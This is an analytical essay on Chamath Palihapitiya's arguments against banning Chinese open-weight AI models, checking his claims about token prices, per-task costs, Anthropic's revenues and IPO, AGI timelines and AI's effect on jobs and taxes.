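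But this assumes that the company does all its AI work on open models. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of enterprise queries, with the rest perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic. If a closed query then costs 50 times as much as an open one, the 5% sent to closed models would account for nearly three-quarters of the bill. A ban would change the price of only the remaining quarter or so. If American open models stayed legal, most of that work could move to them. The last row below assumes that they cost three times as much as Chinese ones.

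| Illustrative case (AI bill before the ban: $50 million) | AI bill after the ban | Share of profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| All work on open models, closed price 50 times higher | $2.5 billion | 24.5% |
| All work on open models, closed price 100 times higher | $5 billion | 49.5% |
| 95% of queries on open models, closed price 50 times higher | $725 million | 6.7% |
| As above, but American open models stay legal | $78 million | 0.3% |

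Losing 6.7% of profit would hurt, but markets absorb shocks of that size fairly often. Most companies are also probably further from Palihapitiya's assumption than the forecast implies. OpenRouter's rankings leave out companies that buy directly from a lab, and those companies were still spending heavily after Kimi K3 came out. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to figures the All-In hosts discussed in October and Wallstreetcn reported.

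Companies would also use less AI if it cost 50 times as much. If an AI summary is worth ten cents to a company and its price rises from one cent to fifty, the company stops buying it and loses nine cents of benefit, not the forty-nine cents of the price increase. The full bill is therefore an upper limit on the damage. But the table leaves out the cost of switching, which Palihapitiya knew from experience. A sudden ban could be disruptive for a few months even if it eventually raised costs only slightly.

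American open models were available as alternatives to Chinese ones. Nvidia was expanding its Nemotron family, and Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model in the same week as Kimi K3. Bessent's threat concerned Chinese companies that distil American models, so it would not have directly restricted Nvidia's or Thinking Machines' models. But Sacks said that barring American companies from using open work already in the public domain would put a dagger through the heart of the American open-source ecosystem. He has a point where American developers build on Chinese models, since a rule would have to define when a modified Kimi no longer counts as Chinese. That supports careful drafting, but falls well short of showing that everyone would end up on closed models.

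Another problem with the prediction about the whole market is that Coca-Cola's extra spending would be other companies' revenue. Google sells closed models, and Amazon and Microsoft host them, so shareholders would gain back on those companies part of what they lost on Coca-Cola. The foreign-rival argument is also weak for this example, because Coca-Cola's biggest rival, PepsiCo, is American too. Axios raised nearly the opposite worry, that cheap Chinese models might leave the American labs unable to justify their prices, in a stock market that depends heavily on a few companies benefiting from the AI boom.

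Palihapitiya's cost argument is much stronger for companies like his own. A software start-up that spends 10% of its revenue on open models could not survive a fiftyfold increase in that cost, and even a threefold increase would take another 20% of revenue. If its foreign competitors kept the cheap models, it would probably lose to them. This is a serious drawback of a ban, but such companies make up very little of the stock market.

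### Would the labs want a ban?

Palihapitiya also said that a ban would make the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI collapse. This seems hard to reconcile with his and Sacks's accusation that the companies were seeking protection, since they would have no obvious reason to lobby for a measure that would ruin them.

He answered that regulation would artificially prop up the labs' revenue. Customers would be paying because the law left them no choice, and the law would apply in only one market. Investors do usually pay less for that kind of revenue, since a new government can remove the protection and customers abroad can still choose Kimi. But if a ban brought a lab another $10 billion a year in American sales, and investors valued that at five times revenue instead of the usual twenty, the lab would still be worth $50 billion more. For its valuation to collapse, investors would have to lose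 faith in its existing revenue, which it earned while customers were free to use Chinese models.

A more plausible version of his argument concerns timing. Both labs were preparing to sell shares to the public that summer. Protection from open-weight competition could have raised their revenue before the sale and left the new shareholders with the long-term damage. This would explain why a lab might want a policy that eventually hurt it, but the argument would need evidence that the labs were asking for a ban.

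That evidence is thin. Sacks said it was disgusting that Anthropic, one of the most successful technology companies ever, had gone to the government for protection from Chinese and American competitors. But Anthropic openly supported different measures. It was doubling its political spending to $40 million and backing Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours safety evaluations, transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and export controls, according to mtslive. In his June essay, Amodei asked for powers to block or reverse releases, which would be a severe problem for the largest American open models but is not a ban on using Chinese ones. Anthropic did not sign the 24 July letter, which suggests that it disagreed with the signatories but doesn't show that it wanted the opposite. Wallstreetcn reported in a headline that OpenAI's Sam Altman had unexpectedly echoed Huang's support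 for open models.

### The case for restrictions

Palihapitiya objected that a ban would impose costs that the market had not set. If Kratsios is right, supporters of restrictions can reply that the market did not set Kimi's low price either. Training a frontier model is very expensive. A rival can distil it by sending it many questions and training on the answers, which gives the rival some of the model's abilities for far less money. If the rival then gives the result away, the original developer may struggle to recover its costs, and eventually nobody has much reason to fund the next frontier model. Open developers would suffer too, since they would have nothing new to distil.

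This is a good argument for stopping distillation, but a ban on using the resulting models is an indirect way to do it. The American companies running Kimi K3 did not distil anything. Anthropic can close the accounts involved, and the government can penalise Moonshot. It is unclear how much of K3's ability came from Fable. Anthropic has also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had used, which weakens its moral position more than it weakens the economic argument.

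In October 2025, Sacks gave the best explanation of a separate worry, dependence on China. He thought open models were perhaps the only part of the AI industry where the United States was behind, and he was uneasy about Chinese models running on critical infrastructure. Beijing can't switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded, so this dependence is milder than relying on a foreign fuel supplier. But Chinese labs could stop publishing new models, and American companies that had built products around Chinese models would then face the months of switching that Palihapitiya described. A rule for power grids and military systems would deal with the most dangerous cases, including the backdoors that he dismissed too quickly. For everyone else, the better remedy is probably a strong American open-weight lab, which he wanted Meta to be.

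The hardest objection for him, which Sacks acknowledged, is that an open release can't be undone. If criminals use Kimi K3 to break into hospitals, Moonshot can't cut them off. In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios noted that Kimi K3 arrived only ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, though general benchmarks don't prove that it matched them at hacking.

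Even so, banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little about this danger. Criminals would ignore the ban, and the weights would stay on servers abroad. The danger comes from the release, which Washington can prevent at an American lab but not at Moonshot. If it restricted only American releases, the most capable open models would still be Chinese. This is the strongest argument on Palihapitiya's side, stronger than anything he said about share prices.

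## His claims about model prices, AI company revenues, AGI and jobs

Palihapitiya's defence of open models rests partly on an economic forecast he has made since at least early 2024. He expects AI models to become a commodity, like crude oil, with suppliers' products all about as good as each other and buyers choosing mainly by price. In a February 2024 episode of All-In, he predicted that open-source models would "crush the value of models to zero economically", even as models became far more useful. He expected the money to go to "picks and shovels", such as chips, and to owners of data that nobody else has. That December, restating a guest's argument, he said the price businesses pay for models would "effectively go to zero".

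The claim is most plausible if it means that prices fall to the cost of computing, since running a model always takes chips and electricity. Once an open-weight model is good enough for a task, any cloud company can host it without having to recover the cost of training it. Hosts undercut each other until the price barely covers their costs. A lab selling a closed model of similar quality has to match that price or lose the customer, and either way it struggles to earn back what it spent on training. Profits go to whoever owns something scarce, such as chips, power, data centres or an application that customers don't want to leave. This would suit Palihapitiya, as an early backer of Groq and the head of 8090. The forecast fails if the best models stay far enough ahead that customers keep paying extra for them.

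By May 2026 he thought the lead had gone. "There is no single best model anymore", he said, according to StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, and he called Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 almost indistinguishable. All three are closed models from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the comparison is decent evidence of a close race between those two companies but weak evidence that open models had caught up with either.

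### Checking his prices

AI labs charge by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. On CNBC in 2026, Palihapitiya called about a million tokens a "barrel of intelligence". He said OpenAI charged $26 a barrel and Anthropic charged $56 for its latest model. Google and Elon Musk's xAI charged about $1, he said, and Chinese developers charged 50 cents, according to Webull's *Chamath Palihapitiya Says Meta and Elon Musk Could End the '$50 Barrel…'*. He estimated that the cheaper rivals were "80 to 95% as good".

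The $1 figures look too low. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook, gives July list prices of $2 per million input tokens for both Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, and output tokens cost more. Palihapitiya may have meant smaller models, but then the claim that they are "80 to 95% as good" is harder to believe.

In June 2026 he made a more careful comparison of what a customer would pay each month to send a billion tokens and receive a billion back: $105,000 for GPT-5.5 Pro, $30,000 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,740 for DeepSeek R1. GPT-5.5 Pro therefore costs about 38 times as much as DeepSeek R1. The bill at list prices is easy to check because it is 1,000 times the sum of the input and output prices per million tokens.

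| Model | His figure | Bill at list prices | Multiple of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $105,000 | $210,000 | 77 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | $35,000 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $30,000 | $30,000 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not given | $5,220 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2,740 | $2,740 | 1 |

Two of his three figures are right, but the one for GPT-5.5 Pro is too low. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists the model at $30 for input and $180 for output, which makes the bill $210,000, twice the $105,000 he gave. The higher figure strengthens his case. OpenAI also offers half-price rates for work that can wait, so he may have compared a discounted price with two undiscounted ones.

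The choice of models matters more. GPT-5.5 Pro is a premium version for especially hard questions, and ordinary GPT-5.5 costs a sixth as much. R1, at the cheap end of his comparison, dates from January 2025, which is very old for an AI model. Opus 4.8 costs less than six times as much as V4 Pro, DeepSeek's much stronger 2026 model. That is still a lot to pay for a model that is only somewhat better, so his argument is reasonable under a fairer comparison, though the price gap is less striking.

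### Cost per finished task

A cheap model can be expensive to use if it often fails. If each attempt costs *c*, succeeds independently with probability *p*, and costs a further *F* in staff time when it fails, a finished task costs on average (*c* + (1 − *p*)*F*) / *p*.

Rolfes applies this to a task that uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, with *F* at $17, or about ten minutes of an employee's time. Opus 4.8 costs 60 cents an attempt, and at a 90% success rate it finishes the task for about $2.56. Meta's Muse Spark costs 13 cents an attempt, but at a 75% success rate it finishes the task for about $5.83. The example shows that a model with a lower token price can cost more per finished task, but Rolfes assumed the success rates and the $17, so it doesn't establish that Opus is cheaper in practice.

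At the prices Palihapitiya used, R1 would cost about six cents an attempt. If failures cost nothing, it would be cheaper overall than Opus as long as it succeeded more than 9% of the time. If each failure cost $17, it would need to succeed about 87% of the time. His "80 to 95% as good" can be read the same way. If a six-cent model is 95% as good as Opus in the sense that it succeeds 85.5% of the time, it is cheaper overall only if a failure costs less than about $10.

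So he is probably right about first drafts and internal search, where someone can ignore a bad answer, and wrong about work where a mistake reaches a customer. He partly accepts this, since he told CNBC that complex tasks such as cybersecurity still need premium models. Google is the more serious threat to Anthropic in Rolfes's figures. At an assumed success rate of 88%, Gemini 3.1 Pro finishes the same task for $2.62, only six cents more than Opus.

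### Revenues and the Groupon comparison

Business customers are looking for cheaper models. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* reported that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had kept its AI costs flat with Chinese open-weight models, and the coding start-up Cursor had built its latest model on Kimi 2.5. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said other chief executives were telling him privately that they got "no value" from AI tools. He competes with the labs for those customers, so his account deserves some caution.

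On 21 July 2026 Palihapitiya compared the labs' business model to that of Groupon, which sold discount vouchers for local businesses. Groupon grew extremely fast and went public in 2011. Its shares then lost more than four-fifths of their value in about a year. Rivals could copy it easily, and many merchants who tried a promotion didn't run another.

Anthropic's customers have so far behaved very differently from Groupon's merchants. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), and $16.95 billion in the third quarter alone, most of it from token usage, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Sacra, a research firm, puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.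 But the five largest customers bring in about a quarter of revenue, and companies of that size can probably afford the engineers to switch models if the savings are big enough.

Prices don't fit the forecast well either. OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4. Rolfes estimates that producing a million output tokens costs a lab $6 to $8, while Anthropic charges $25 for them with Opus 4.8. That gap should shrink in a commodity market. At the low end of the market, Rolfes thinks Meta and xAI already sell below cost.

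Palihapitiya's forecast about chips and power has held up much better. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing. It has committed itself to $895.4 billion of computing, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth also slowed in that quarter, and suppliers will still expect payment if it slows much further.

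The operating figures are a better guide to the business than the far larger net loss, $23.3 billion for the quarter, that critics sometimes cite. Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of that loss to non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Accounting rules can record such a loss when a company's own value rises.

### What the share offering can show

On 26 September Palihapitiya predicted that Anthropic's share offering would be a "blockbuster" but that recent events would weigh on the price. He thought buyers would have a margin of safety at a valuation around $1 trillion. In a clip quoted in the same post, he said the offering would probably clear at a much lower price than anyone expected, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath says Anthropic's IPO will clear below expectations* (2026).

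Anthropic sold its IPO shares at $83 each, above the expected range and at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). This mostly counts against Palihapitiya, although the valuation was about a third less than the $2.3 trillion that 24/7 Wall St. had mentioned in mid-September.

The shares moved a lot in their first two weeks of trading, much more than the long-run price of tokens did. The Associated Press reported that they closed up 17% on the first day, 19 November. Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that they traded back near $83 the next day before closing at $88.91. Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune that they fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December Fortune reported that they were about 45% above it.

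A high valuation shows that investors with a lot of money at stake reject Palihapitiya's forecast, or at least expect Anthropic to escape it. It also lets the company raise money cheaply and outlast rivals. But it can't show that the investors are right. Groupon's shares, for example, rose about 31% on their first day. Some of Anthropic's buyers also had other reasons to want it well funded. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares and Broadcom about $1 billion, and both supply Anthropic's computing.

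Anthropic would need much higher revenue and strong margins to justify the price. PitchBook (2026) calculated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion required gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Scaled up roughly to a $1.5 trillion valuation, the required revenue is about $540 billion to $700 billion, or eight to ten times the third quarter's annual rate. Even with that revenue, Anthropic could fall short of the required margins if tokens sold for little more than the cost of computing.

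Palihapitiya's forecast has no deadline, which makes it hard to refute. Dan Primack of Axios wrote in early 2025 that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on the labs. In Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*, Primack admits that the labs have since released much stronger models and massively increased their revenues. Palihapitiya's forecast has been wrong about the labs' revenues for more than two years, though a price war among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still make it right.

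### AGI and the judgment of agents

AGI could invalidate Palihapitiya's commodity forecast, which assumes that other labs keep catching up with the leader. If one lab's models became good enough to speed up its own research, that lab might widen its lead, and customers would pay a great deal for the best model.

He rarely argues about AGI in those terms. In 2023 he thought "AGI type outcomes" were bad enough to justify licensing models, but by 2026 he was mostly asking who benefits from talk of disaster. When an Anthropic safety researcher's resignation note warning of human extinction spread online in September, he treated it as a threat to the share offering, 24/7 Wall St. reported. He has a point, because a company that believes its product might kill everyone has to tell investors so, but this has no bearing on whether the researcher was right.

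*Joe Rogan Experience #2494*, a summary of Palihapitiya's May 2026 interview with Rogan, includes an estimate that about two years remain to make AI safe. The summary doesn't label speakers, so the estimate may not be Palihapitiya's. If it is his, it is hard to reconcile with his dismissal of Anthropic's warnings as "crying wolf" a month earlier.

In April 2023 he made his firmest forecast about AI ability, saying that agents would take decades to replace good human judgment. In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025, and METR found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach tasks that take a person a month of full-time work in late 2027 and a year in late 2028.

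METR measures something narrower than judgment. Its tasks are largely software, the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and someone else has already decided that each task is worth doing. Much of what people call good judgment is making that decision, or noticing that a project should stop. A 50% success rate is also far too low for anyone to hand over responsibility. Still, completing 27 hours of difficult work requires many smaller judgments.

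The Remote Labor Index comes closer to what he meant, because it measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Nobody can confirm Palihapitiya's forecast before the 2040s, but agents could prove it wrong much sooner, and "decades" now looks much too slow.

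However, he overestimated what AI agents could do in the short term. In the same 2023 episode, he said that one-person teams using agents could rebuild a large company's software "in less than a year". According to All-In Predictions, this did not happen because the agents of 2023 got stuck in loops and were too unreliable for the job.

### Jobs, taxes and tiny companies

Palihapitiya sees AI as an economic leveller. In 2023 he described funding one-person teams as a way to "arm the rebels". *Chamath Palihapitiya says there’s a ‘reasonable case to make’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he said that November that AI could lead to tens or hundreds of millions of one- or two-person start-ups. An automated system might give them $100,000 or $500,000 at a time, and the few that succeeded would later raise $100 million or more. He thought the venture capitalist's job might disappear. He had already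 suggested that $50 million over four years might be a better size for a fund than the $1 billion he once raised.

The logic is good as far as it goes, because companies that need less money have less need for venture capitalists. But investors have so far done nearly the opposite. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture money committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026. Palihapitiya's own company raised $135 million in June 2026.

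His reasoning about models also applies to these start-ups. If one person with agents can rebuild an expensive program, another person can copy the rebuilt version, and the price of software falls towards the cost of making it. Customers would gain a lot, but most of the tiny companies wouldn't unless they also had data or customer relationships that others couldn't copy.

Palihapitiya is optimistic about employment. He told Axios (2026) in June that a jobs apocalypse makes an "incredible headline" but ignores how new technology has historically let people do more things in a day. He expected the "35 things" people do in a day to become 300 over the next thousand years. When Primack suggested that robots might replace plumbers, Palihapitiya asked who would run the plumbing business.

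A thousand years is an odd period to choose, because Primack was worried about his 15-year-old daughter's career and a trend over centuries can include several bad decades. In Britain, for example, wages rose much more slowly than output per worker in the early 19th century. One owner running a fleet of robots also doesn't make up for twenty lost plumbing jobs. The investor Vinod Khosla expects AI to be able to do 80% of all jobs from about 2030, according to Fortune (2026), but that doesn't necessarily mean it will replace the people who have them.

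The employment figures support Palihapitiya for now. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. But layoff counts don't include people companies never hired, and hiring has stalled.

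This is hard to reconcile with what he said about tax a month earlier. In the Rogan interview, he argued that taxing work becomes untenable as AI eliminates traditional labour, and he called for a universal basic income funded directly by companies, according to Shortform's *#2494*. OpenAI has a similar worry and wants governments to rely less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on corporate income and capital gains, according to Fortune (2026).

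The two positions are compatible in a weaker form. People might keep their jobs while a growing share of income goes to the owners of AI, so taxes on wages would raise less. That would be a good reason to change the tax system, but a much weaker reason to introduce a universal basic income. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards holds a more consistent version of his view. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, she doubts that AI will create a permanently idle class but still wants a better safety net. It is also hard to call AI a leveller while expecting companies to amass profits with very little labour.

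Companies would also have to pay several times as much tax as they do now before the government could stop taxing work. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income and payroll taxes raised about $4.1 trillion of the federal government's $4.9 trillion in revenue, while corporate income tax raised about $0.5 trillion.

Palihapitiya thinks this would make government more accountable, because 300 companies paying a trillion dollars could demand more for their money than 300 million scattered taxpayers. They probably could, but they could also demand rules that suited them, and a government that depended on them for its revenue would find it hard to refuse. The 300 companies would presumably include Anthropic and OpenAI.
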